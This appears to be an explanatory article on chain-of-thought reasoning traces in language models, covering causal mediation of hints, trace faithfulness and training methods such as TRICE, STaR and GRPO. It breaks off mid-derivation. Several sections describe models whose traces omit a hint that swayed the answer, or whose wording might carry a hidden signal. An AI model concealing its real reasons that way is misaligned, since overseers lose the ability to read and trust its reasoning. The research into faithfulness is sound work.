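# Chains of Thought and Proof Traces as Intermediate Variables in Language Models

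## What a reasoning trace is, and what it means to call it latent or causal

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Given a hard question, many of these models write intermediate text before they answer, such as a few lines of arithmetic, pages of argument with false starts, or a formal proof. This text is a reasoning trace, usually called a chain of thought. Users first obtained traces by putting worked examples in the prompt or by telling the model to think step by step. Since about 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good final answers, to produce "reasoning models" that write long traces without such prompting.

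Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that one of these models solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026, and it calls the science of what the traces do "far from settled".

A reasoning trace comes between a question and an answer. It can be a latent variable, a mediator, or both, depending partly on how the language model produces text. In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that is included in a model of the data but missing from the data. In causal inference, a mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect.

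### One token at a time

Text enters and leaves a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To choose the next token, the network runs everything written so far through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. The topmost state at the end of the text yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a sampler draws one, and the new token joins the text. Then the procedure runs again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

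S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_0 is the question, M is one run of the network, and ⊕ means "append".

Suppose a language model is asked for 47 × 36. To answer at once, it has to compute 1692 in a single pass through its layers. With a trace, it can write "47 × 30 = 1410", then "47 × 6 = 282", then add the two. Each step takes less work than the whole problem, and the addition uses results already written. A large model may well manage this product without a trace, but with long enough numbers its layers can't do all the work in one pass, and a longer trace can provide the extra steps.

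Theorems about the transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, support this intuition. A transformer does most of its work in parallel and only a little in series. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering without written steps, can solve only problems in a small class called AC⁰, roughly what shallow circuits of simple logic gates can compute. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a trace adds little if its length grows as the logarithm of the question's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the question's length. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase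 in the number of steps strictly enlarges the set of solvable problems.

Results of this kind show that some setting of the network's weights would perform the task, but not that a trained model does. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) instead gives limits that hold however the model is trained. Replacing the trace with text that carries none of its content lowers accuracy to a ceiling fixed by the task, or to chance if the task is maximally serial. The paper tests this on small transformers that multiply long strings of elements from a finite group. The transformers reached perfect accuracy at every length with a trace and dropped to chance when the experimenters erased it.

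In a standard transformer, only the text carries information from one sampled token to the next. Every hidden state is a function of the tokens up to that point, so discarding the hidden states and running the network again on the same text produces the same states. Deployed systems store earlier results in a key-value cache, but Levy and colleagues point out that the cache only saves time and holds nothing that could not be recomputed from the tokens.

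Some of the model's computation may happen outside the written trace. When the model writes its answer, it can still attend to the hidden states at the question's tokens, which may already encode a guess. But a state at layer 10 can feed layer 11 of a later token and never layer 5, so a chain of dependent steps that stays out of the text can have no more steps than the model has layers. Longer chains have to pass through the generated tokens.

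Even if a model needs its reasoning tokens, it may not use them according to their ordinary meaning. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word each time. The person needs the board, but a visitor could still misread it. Their numerical example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program builds the sequence but writes every entry ten too high, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It subtracts ten when it reads an entry, adds ten when it writes one, and corrects the last entry before reporting it. The program's answer is right, but every entry it writes down is false if taken at face value. Whether trained models do anything like this is an empirical question. Levy and colleagues allow that pretraining on ordinary language may push a model towards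 using words in roughly their ordinary sense.

### Two senses of "latent"

Most collections of questions and answers contain no reasoning. Write x for a question, y for its answer, and z for a trace that could have led from one to the other. Nobody wrote z down, so in the statistician's sense it is latent. A model that writes a trace and then answers gives the answer this probability:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

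The marginal likelihood of the answer is the probability that the model writes a particular trace, multiplied by the probability that it then gives the answer, summed over all possible traces.

Suppose a model asked to compute 47 × 36 can write only two traces, one sound and one with an error. It writes the sound trace with probability 0.6, after which it answers 1692 with probability 0.95. Otherwise it writes the flawed trace, after which it answers 1692 with probability 0.05. The marginal likelihood of 1692 is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. Given that the model answered 1692, the probability that it wrote the sound trace is 0.57/0.59, or about 0.97. The posterior over traces is the probability of each trace given both the question and the correct answer.

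A real model has too many possible traces to sum over. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ traces of 100 tokens each. Training methods such as TRICE, which use questions and answers without annotated reasoning, therefore estimate the sum from samples.

"Latent" has another meaning in this literature, which causes confusion. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) uses "latent thought" for extra steps of computation that are never expressed in language, such as running the same layers repeatedly or feeding a hidden vector back into the model in place of a token. The claim that only text passes between steps does not hold for this kind of computation. A trace that is latent in the statistical sense is missing from the training data but readable when the model runs, whereas reasoning in hidden vectors is unreadable when the model runs, regardless of what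 the training data contained.

### Which arrows are there

The marginal-likelihood formula holds even if the trace is idle. Should p(y|x,z) come out the same for every z, the sum collapses to that one number and the trace makes no difference to the answer. Finding out whether this is so takes an experiment, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, ran one. They begin from the possible causal graphs, in which an arrow means "influences":

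- Chain: question → trace → answer. The question affects the answer only by way of the trace.
- Common cause: trace ← question → answer. The question produces both, and the trace has no influence on the answer.
- Full connection: the chain, plus a direct arrow from question to answer.

They add a fourth graph, isolation, in which no arrow reaches the answer. The upstream variable they vary is the instruction (the task description, examples and wording). The underlying problem stays fixed, so an "isolated" answer may still come straight from the problem.

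In a transformer, the answer's tokens can attend to everything before them, so the answer can always depend on both the instruction and the trace. How much the trained network uses each one varies from case to case. To measure this, Bao and colleagues held the instruction constant and replaced the trace, either with a correct worked solution or with a version containing random digits. Then they held the trace constant and changed the instruction, either by rewording it or by adding a remark such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer.

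GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, showed different causal structures on different tasks. On grade-school word problems, its accuracy was 74.2 percent with its own traces, 100 percent with correct ones and 1.8 percent with corrupted ones, while changes to the instruction made no significant difference, which indicates a chain. On the addition of long numbers, corrupting the trace lowered accuracy only from 78.2 to 76.4 percent, but the biasing remark lowered it to 22.8 percent with the trace untouched. This indicates a common cause, as does the fact that the final answer was right in more than 60 percent of the cases where the written addition was wrong. Multiplication showed both arrows, or full connection. Of 24 pairings of a model with a task, ten showed full connection, five a common cause, five isolation and four a chain.

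These models are old, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. The method also treats an arrow as missing when its effect merely fails a significance test, and Bao and colleagues concede that every pairing they examined is some mixture. If all the arrows are present to some degree, it is more useful to know how strong each effect is.

### Splitting an effect in two

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a standard way to measure this in causal inference. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, Pearl (2013) recalls the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy itself raises the risk of clots. The pill might therefore raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, and its overall effect would not reveal either.

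For a language model, let the cause be a hint. A multiple-choice question appears either plain or with a line saying that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes a trace and answers. Because a trace is just text, an experimenter can also cross the conditions, putting the trace from the hinted run under the plain question, or the reverse. Suppose the probability of answering B comes out like this:

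| | Trace from the plain question | Trace from the hinted question |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Question with the hint | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The total effect is the change from adding the hint and letting everything that depends on it change too, or 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The indirect effect is the change from leaving the hint out and replacing only the trace with the one the hint would have produced, or 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The direct effect is the change from adding the hint while keeping the trace as it would have been without it, or 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.

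These add up to 0.45, and the remaining 0.05 is an interaction. It is calculated as 0.70 − 0.50 − 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.05, which is the formula for "mediated interaction" in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. It measures how much larger the hinted trace's effect is when the hint is also visible. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives a medical parallel. Acid reflux inflames the gullet, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only if the reflux continues, because otherwise the damage heals. Similarly, a trace might favour B without settling on it, and the hint, still visible above, would then lead the model to answer B.

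The share of the effect that goes through the trace therefore has no single value. It is 0.30 out of 0.50, or 60 percent, when measured without the hint in view, and 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 out of 0.50, or 70 percent, when measured with it. Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects add up exactly in linear systems, but language models are not linear.

The indirect effect is also a close relative of the marginal likelihood. Write x* for the plain question and x for the hinted one. In the simple case where nothing else influences both trace and answer, Pearl's formula becomes

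indirect effect = Σ_z p(B|x*,z) [p(z|x) − p(z|x*)]

This is the same sum over traces, but the weights on the traces come from the hinted question instead of the plain one. The chance of answering B after each trace is still the chance given the plain question.

Such quantities are hard to obtain for human patients. As Pearl explains, one would have to observe the same person both treated and untreated, so estimates rest on assumptions about what else might link the mediator to the outcome. Researchers can rerun a language model from an identical state as often as they like, and its only input is the text in front of it, so the assumptions that are hard to justify in medicine hold more or less by construction. The remaining concern is that artificial text may not make sense in context. For example, a trace containing "as the professor suggests" makes no sense after a question that mentions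 no professor, and a model's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, made this measurement and restricted it to traces that never mention the hint. In three small open models, the traces written under the professor's hint had an indirect effect clearly above zero on every dataset. The direct effect mostly dominated when the answer was in a line of metadata, and the indirect effect did when black squares marked the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava report that the model they used to detect mentions of the hint caught only 31 percent of them, so some of these traces may have mentioned it. They repeated two of their other tests on traces with no hint words, and those findings held.

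*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also tests where in the trace the influence builds up. It takes 40 silent traces from a medical experiment and cuts each one off at every fourth sentence. It then places each fragment under the same question, without the misleading cue, and has the model answer 30 times. Any drift towards the planted answer must have come through the fragment.

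### Helping, causing and describing

An indirect effect is evidence that a trace's content influences the answer. Whether writing a trace improves the answer is a separate question, as is whether the trace is faithful, meaning that its text describes the computation that produced the answer. Discussions often infer one of these properties from another, but none of the three establishes either of the others.

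A trace can improve a model's answers even when its content contributes nothing. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and Merrill (2024) trained transformers to solve two hard algorithmic tasks by writing rows of dots. The same models failed these tasks when they had to answer immediately. The training required special, dense supervision, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) shows that large open-weight models can now get the benefit from a few examples in the prompt. On a task that requires recalling two facts and adding them, 50 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Kimi, a Chinese model, from 27.3 to 35.6 percent, and 50 dots raised that of DeepSeek, another Chinese model, from 21.1 to 24.1 percent. The filler has to come after the question. These results are consistent with the theorems about serial work, because extra tokens give the network more room to compute in parallel even when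 they pass no intermediate result along.

A trace's content can also cause an answer and make it worse. If B is wrong in the example above, the hinted trace has raised the chance of a mistake by 0.30. Even without a misleading hint, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) predicts that a trace should bring no gain, or a loss, on tasks shallow enough for the network to solve in a single run, because the extra tokens only add noise.

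A trace can also cause an answer without accurately describing the reasons for it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three reasoning models and found, over 45,000 generations, that the hints changed the outputs but the models didn't say so. An inserted hint that changes the output is a cause of it, whether or not the model reports it. In *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist describes a more sinister possibility, in which a trace gives one reason for an answer while its wording carries a hidden signal that supports the answer for a different reason. The answer would depend entirely on the trace, but a reader would infer the wrong reason for it.

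The same post shows that the inference fails in reverse. A model asked which language most people in Paris speak can find the answer in one run of the network. It may then write an accurate account of how it found the answer and give the answer separately. If the account is edited to say that everyone in France speaks Italian, the model may still answer French. The editing test would then show that the trace didn't affect the answer, even though the original trace was accurate.

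Zaman and Srivastava add that a trace can be incomplete without being false. A network performs a vast number of operations, and any paragraph about its computation leaves most of them out. In their view, a trace that doesn't mention a hint is often incomplete in this way. That seems right as a point about definitions, but it does little to help someone reading the trace to find out whether a hint swayed the answer.

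Testing whether a chain of thought accurately describes a model's computation requires examining the network's internals. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret models, and it calls for causal checks on the internals before anyone relies on them. The main tool is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Suppose a model's chain of thought describes finding 47 × 36 by computing 47 × 6 separately and adding it to 47 × 30. A researcher can run the model on 47 × 38, find the hidden state that seems to hold 47 × 8 = 376, and copy it into the first run where 282 should be. If the description is accurate, the answer should change from 1692 to 1786.

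Merely finding 282 in the hidden states would prove much less, because a network can hold information it never uses. For example, in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), small transformers learned to compare and sort items without writing a trace. The answer became easier to read off their hidden states in the deeper layers, but causal tracing, a form of patching, showed that the answer depended mostly on states in layers 1 to 7.

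## TRICE: training on questions and answers when no reasoning is annotated

Questions with known answers are easier to collect than worked solutions, which somebody has to write. A developer may therefore have the question x and the answer y for thousands of problems, but the reasoning z for none of them. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) introduces TRICE, a method for training a language model on such data. The paper is the clearest statement of the view that a trace is a latent variable.

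TRICE is no longer in use as a training method. Developers now mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and training makes the traces that lead to right answers more probable. The usual algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of traces for each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists GRPO in the same table as STaR, the method that TRICE was designed to improve. TRICE is still worth studying because its mathematics shows what a model can learn from answers alone, and much of that applies to the newer methods.

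### What the training maximises

The quantity to maximise is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, log p(y|x), averaged over the training questions. Phan and colleagues simplify it with one assumption, that a trace fixes its answer. They count the closing statement of the answer as part of the trace, so if a trace ends with "The answer is (a)", the answer is (a). The probability p(y|x,z) is then either 1 or 0. Writing it as c(z,y), where c stands for "correct", gives

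p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) c(z,y)

Training needs the gradient of this, meaning the direction in which to nudge the model's adjustable numbers. Only p(z|x) depends on those numbers. Since the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, ∇p(z|x) equals p(z|x) ∇log p(z|x), and therefore

∇log p(y|x) = Σ_z c(z,y) ∇p(z|x) / p(y|x)

= Σ_z [p(z|x) c(z,y) / p(y|x)] ∇log p(z|x)

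= Σ_z p(z|x,y) ∇log p(z|x)

By Bayes' rule, the expression in square brackets is the posterior over traces. The term ∇log p(z|x) is the ordinary gradient for training on a written trace z. Because the data contains no written traces, training averages this gradient over all possible traces, weighting each by its probability given the question and the correct answer.

Expectation-maximization is a general method for fitting models when some data is missing. It alternates between computing the posterior over the missing values under the current model and refitting the model to the completed data. TRICE is a version of this method in which the missing values are reasoning traces. It uses random samples of traces because there are too many to list.

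### A memory with one trace per question

Sampling from the posterior is the hard part. A model can easily write a trace from a question, but the posterior also conditions on the answer. Phan and colleagues use Markov-chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that keep one current sample and repeatedly replace it at random. The replacement rule ensures that, in the long run, each possible sample turns up as often as the posterior requires. The procedure goes like this:

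1. Before training, store one trace for each question in a memory. The prompt for this trace may include the correct answer as a hint.
2. Draw a batch of questions and have the model write a fresh trace for each, without the answer in view.
3. If the fresh trace reaches the right answer, put it in the memory in place of the old one. If it doesn't, keep the old one.
4. Adjust the model to make the stored traces more probable, skipping any question whose stored trace is still wrong.
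5. Go back to step 2 with a new batch.

The rule in step 3 is a special case of a standard one, the Metropolis–Hastings rule. With traces proposed by the model itself, that rule accepts a fresh trace z′ in place of the stored trace z with probability

min{1, p(y|x,z′) / p(y|x,z)}

When both probabilities can only be 0 or 1 and the stored trace is right, this equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

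On average, the memory gets a new trace for a question after 1/p(y|x) attempts. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, the memory keeps the same trace for about ten attempts and the model trains on it each time, so hard questions still contribute to training. However, an old trace comes from an earlier version of the model, so it is not quite a sample from the current posterior. This error shrinks as the model improves, because the memory replaces traces more often.

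The hints in step 1 did not always help. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, filling the memory with hinted traces made training slower and the results worse, so Phan and colleagues started from unhinted traces there. They also tried training a second model to propose traces from the answer, an idea that Variational Reasoning later took up. At first the second model learned to write empty traces. After some tuning, it copied the main model's reasoning and added the correct answer at the end. One trace calculated a loss of 10,000 dollars on a house and then gave the answer as 70,000.

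### A question with three kinds of trace

Suppose that, for some question, a model writes a sound trace with probability 0.5, a lucky trace with probability 0.2, and a trace that reaches a wrong answer with probability 0.3. A sound trace reaches the right answer by valid steps, while a lucky trace reaches it despite containing an error.

The marginal likelihood of the right answer is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Given the right answer, the posterior probability of a sound trace is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. For a lucky trace it is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and for a trace with a wrong answer it is 0.

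The memory settles at the same proportions. Let s be the long-run probability that the stored trace is sound. After each attempt, the stored trace is sound if the fresh one is sound, or if the fresh one fails and the old one was sound. So s = 0.5 + 0.3s, which again gives s = 0.5/0.7.

After one full step of expectation-maximization, the model's distribution over traces equals the posterior. The model now answers correctly every time, so the marginal likelihood is 1 and cannot improve, yet 29 percent of the traces are unsound. A model that wrote only sound traces would also score 1, and so would one that wrote only lucky traces. The objective depends only on the combined probability of the two kinds, so answers alone give no basis for telling them apart.

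Phan and colleagues show a trace from their trained model that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The task was to find the length of Samantha's surname, which has three letters fewer than Bobbie's. If Bobbie's surname lost two letters, it would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's. "Grey" has four letters, so Bobbie's surname has 4 × 2 + 2 = 10 and Samantha's has 7. The model used five as the length of Jamie's name, doubled it to ten, did not add the two letters back, and subtracted three. The two mistakes cancelled out, so the trace counted as correct in training.

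### Learning from failures too

One stored trace gives a noisy estimate of the average in the gradient formula. Phan and colleagues subtract a control variate from this estimate, a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the noise and whose average is known to be zero. This removes some of the noise without changing the estimate's average.

Here the control variate comes from the fresh trace, whether or not it was right. The probabilities of all traces always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0:

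Σ_z p(z|x) ∇log p(z|x) = Σ_z ∇p(z|x) = 0

TRICE subtracts β times the fresh trace's gradient. For each question, β is the share of the other questions in the batch whose fresh trace was correct, counting only questions that have a correct trace in memory. If β is 0.7, the weights in the example are as follows.

| Fresh trace | Probability | Weight on the fresh trace | Weight on the old stored trace |
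|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 | +0.3 | none (replaced) |
| Lucky | 0.2 | +0.3 | none (replaced) |
| Wrong answer | 0.3 | −0.7 | +1 |

When the fresh trace is right, it also becomes the stored trace, so its net weight is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. When it is wrong, the model trains toward the old stored trace at full weight and away from the fresh one at weight 0.7. If g_s, g_l and g_w are the average gradients of the sound, lucky and wrong traces, the average update is about 0.364 g_s + 0.146 g_l − 0.21 g_w. By the zero-sum identity, 0.5 g_s + 0.2 g_l + 0.3 g_w = 0, so −0.21 g_w equals 0.35 g_s + 0.14 g_l. The total is about 0.71 g_s + 0.29 g_l, which is again the posterior average.

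As accuracy rises towards 1, successes get weights close to 0 and failures become rare, so the noise in the updates fades. Early in training, β is close to 0 and failures get little weight, which makes sense because there are many ways to fail and each is weak evidence about how to succeed. But at every value of β, a trace that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same weight as one with sound reasoning.

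### STaR, and voting over traces

TRICE grew out of *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *STaR* gave a model a few worked examples, had it write a trace and an answer for every training question, and kept the traces that led to right answers. For the questions the model got wrong, *STaR* showed it the right answer and asked for a trace justifying that answer, a step the paper calls rationalization. It then trained the original model on everything collected, as if no hint had been given, and used the trained model to write the next set of traces.

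The loop worked well for its time. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, reached 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When trained to answer directly, the same model scored 60.0 percent and GPT-3, which is thirty times larger, scored 73.0 percent. On GSM8K, the loop raised GPT-J's score from 5.8 to 10.7 percent.

Zelikman and colleagues wrote down the sum over traces and described STaR as an approximation to a reinforcement-learning objective. Phan and colleagues interpret STaR as a biased form of expectation-maximization and attribute the bias to several causes. STaR takes the model's top choice at every token, so it gets only one trace per question. It trains for many steps on the same set, until the model has nearly memorised it. It also drops any question the model gets wrong both with and without a hint.

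The objectives also differ slightly. STaR's is the probability of a right answer, p(y|x), while TRICE's is the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so a question that the model solves 1 percent of the time contributes a hundredth as much to training under STaR as under TRICE, and the model may effectively stop learning from it. By the end of training, STaR had no valid trace for about 20 percent of the GSM8K training questions, compared with about 1 percent for TRICE.

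Zelikman and colleagues had the model pick its most likely token at each step. When they sampled more randomly, the model reached more right answers by wrong reasoning, and training on those traces made it worse. In arithmetic, the written working became nonsense. TRICE samples from the model's full distribution and mostly avoids these problems, perhaps because its base model was much stronger.

The sum over traces also appears when a trained model answers questions. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 traces per question and took the most common final answer. With PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The vote estimates which answer has the highest marginal likelihood. It needs no weights because sampling already produces probable traces more often.

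To see why voting helps, suppose that in the example the 0.3 belongs to a single wrong trace, while the 0.5 is spread over dozens of differently worded sound ones. Picking the most probable trace then gives the wrong answer, but a vote of 40 traces gives the right one more than 99 times in 100. The vote also includes the lucky traces, and the count doesn't show how many there were.

### The results

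Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 tasks including logic puzzles, date calculations and film recommendations. They kept the weights of a medium-sized version of PaLM 2 fixed and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before each question. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a single trace per question except in the last column.

| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | GSM8K, vote of 40 |
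|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| Direct tuning (no traces) | 70.4 | 19.4 | – |
| Human-written traces | – | 58.6 | 73.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 | 87.0 |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| TRICE, starting from human-written examples | 76.7 | 77.7 | 86.6 |

Training on the human-written solutions to the GSM8K training questions gave 58.6 percent accuracy, 16 points less than TRICE got from the answers alone. Phan and colleagues suspect that a model trained on human solutions mostly learns to imitate people's phrasing. The model also overfitted badly, so they had to stop that run early.

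On BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE beat direct tuning by only 2.4 points without human-written examples to start from, and STaR did worse than direct tuning. Most of these tasks have only 150 training questions and 100 test questions. The control variate raised accuracy by 5 points on average, but more than a third of that gain came from one puzzle about who is lying, where it raised accuracy from 51 to 99 percent.

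Rejection sampling draws four new traces for each question and trains on those that reach the right answer, with no memory of earlier traces. In Phan and colleagues' GSM8K results, it scored 77.9 percent and TRICE scored 74.7, and the gap was wider with voting. They nevertheless write in their discussion that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling on these benchmarks. TRICE did reach high accuracy on the training questions much faster. The evidence therefore supports training a model on its own traces that reach right answers, but is weaker on whether TRICE's memory improves the final result.

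### What a fixed answer hides

The assumption that a trace determines its answer holds only because the answer is the last thing in the trace. The reasoning before it can imply a different answer. In another example from the trained model, loquats are the cheapest fruit on a stall and plums cost less than apples, so plums are the second most expensive. The model wrote that apples cost more than plums but less than loquats, which would put apples second, and then chose plums. This mismatch doesn't affect c(z,y), which uses only the final words of the trace.

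It helps to split the trace into the reasoning r and the closing answer a:

p(z|x) = p(r|x) p(a|x,r)

Whether the network uses its reasoning depends on whether p(a|x,r) changes with r. TRICE's notation includes this term in p(z|x), where z is the whole trace, and then has an arrow from z to the answer. Its causal graph, in the sense described earlier, is a chain from question to trace to answer by definition, whether or not the network uses its reasoning.

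Suppose the network's answer depends only on the question. Then p(a|x,r) is the same for every r, so a right answer carries no information about the reasoning that came before it. The posterior over r equals the model's ordinary distribution over r, and by the zero-sum identity the average gradient for the reasoning is zero. Training would still improve the answers, but it would affect the reasoning only as a side effect of changing the parameters used for both.

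Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 puzzle tasks using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. To measure how much the trace mattered, they cut it off at every token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace. A score near zero on this measure means the model had settled on its answer before the trace began.

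The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without a trace. On the tasks where the trace had ended up unimportant and too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, direct answering did as well as training with traces, or slightly better. On the rest, training with traces scored about 18 points higher.

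These are small models on tasks like rotating a matrix, which a network may well manage in one run, so the counts shouldn't be applied to large reasoning models on hard mathematics. Two changes also reduced the problem. On eight of the worst tasks, training first on 64 traces from a stronger model raised the final score from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Adding the score to the reward also raised it, without reducing accuracy.

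### How often training rewards unsound reasoning

The worked example used a made-up figure of 29 percent for the share of rewarded traces that were lucky. The real rate depends heavily on how easy it is to get the right answer by chance. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so blind guessing succeeds a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues warned in 2022 that yes-or-no tasks would fill STaR's training set with poor traces. Phan and colleagues likewise found wrong reasons behind right answers much more often on BIG-Bench Hard, which has many multiple-choice tasks, than on GSM8K. Even their starting prompt for a task on judging arguments valid or invalid had this problem. They built it from the base model's own right answers, and one of its three examples contains the claim that the conclusion follows "necessarily" before the answer "invalid".

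Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems with open answers, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. They then asked models which of two responses was better and why. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its explanation was flawed 26 percent of the time. The figure was 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task. They counted an explanation as flawed if it didn't match one a human had given, so some of these may have been good reasons that the human didn't mention.

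In *FAPO*, however, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found errors in 20 to 40 percent of the right-answer traces that three open models produced on a standard set of mathematics training problems. They then trained one of the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its right answers stayed at around 30 percent. Penalising the flawed traces slowed the early gains but led to higher accuracy in the end, which suggests that these traces help a weak model but hold back a stronger one.

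That study used another language model, Qwen3-32B, as the grader. Ding and colleagues report that many such graders are too harsh and penalize things like unsimplified fractions, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a program can check every step, as in Lean-STaR.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers alone and had a different language model check the traces several times. Among responses with correct answers, the share with sound traces rose from the earliest steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

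They also prove that if sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones do, GRPO on average makes sound traces more likely and unsound traces less likely. This is consistent with the worked example, where sound traces are always right and unsound ones are right 0.2/0.5 = 40 percent of the time. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.7, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.46. A sound trace therefore scores +0.65, as does an unsound trace that reaches the right answer. A trace with a wrong answer scores −1.53, which brings the average for all unsound traces down to −0.65.

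Training therefore discourages lucky reasoning only indirectly, when the same bad habit that succeeds on one attempt fails on others, as careless arithmetic usually does. It does not discourage a habit that reliably produces right answers for bad reasons, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in such cases.

Recalling a memorised answer is one such habit. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines traces in which a failing derivation suddenly jumps to the right result. When the model had to answer without a trace, the right answer was among its top candidates for 83 percent of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63 percent of the problems with other kinds of flawed but successful trace. In chess, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) found that GRPO with rewards only for the answer raised accuracy but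 sharply degraded the reasoning. Nearly 70 percent of one model's predictions contradicted its own analysis of the winning chances. Adding rewards for the analysis gave the same accuracy with much better reasoning.

The newest evidence doesn't rely on a grader. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) took traces that had reached right answers, kept the first 90 percent of each, and had the model finish them again. For short traces on hard problems, only about 74 percent of the new endings were right. Some of the original answers must have been guesses, which training would have rewarded in full. Many traces that had ended in a wrong answer also led to right ones on another try.

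Qian and colleagues then replaced each trace's reward with its average success over eight new endings, which estimates p(y|x,z) instead of treating it as 0 or 1. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 95.4 percent on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 91.5 percent with ordinary GRPO. They picked the best checkpoint of each run by its AIME scores, so both numbers are probably a little high. When they kept 99 percent of each trace, which often already included the answer, the score was only 90.6 percent.

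The test measures how reliably a trace leads to the right answer, which is close to soundness but not the same. A sound trace can score badly if it stops just before a difficult last step, and a model that has memorised the answer will give it after almost any trace, even a nonsensical one.

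## Variational Reasoning: a second model that proposes traces from the answer

TRICE needs the model to reach a right answer unaided, which can take many attempts on a hard question. A second model, given the answer, could propose better traces sooner. Phan and colleagues tried this, but their second model sometimes learned to write empty traces. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*.

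### The evidence lower bound

Call the second model the proposer, and write q(z|x,y) for the probability that it writes trace z when it sees both the question and the answer. Multiplying and dividing each term of the marginal likelihood by q gives

log p(y|x) = log Σ_z q(z|x,y) [p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z|x,y)]

The sum is now an average over the proposer's traces. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

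log p(y|x) ≥ Σ_z q(z|x,y) log [p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / q(z|x,y)]

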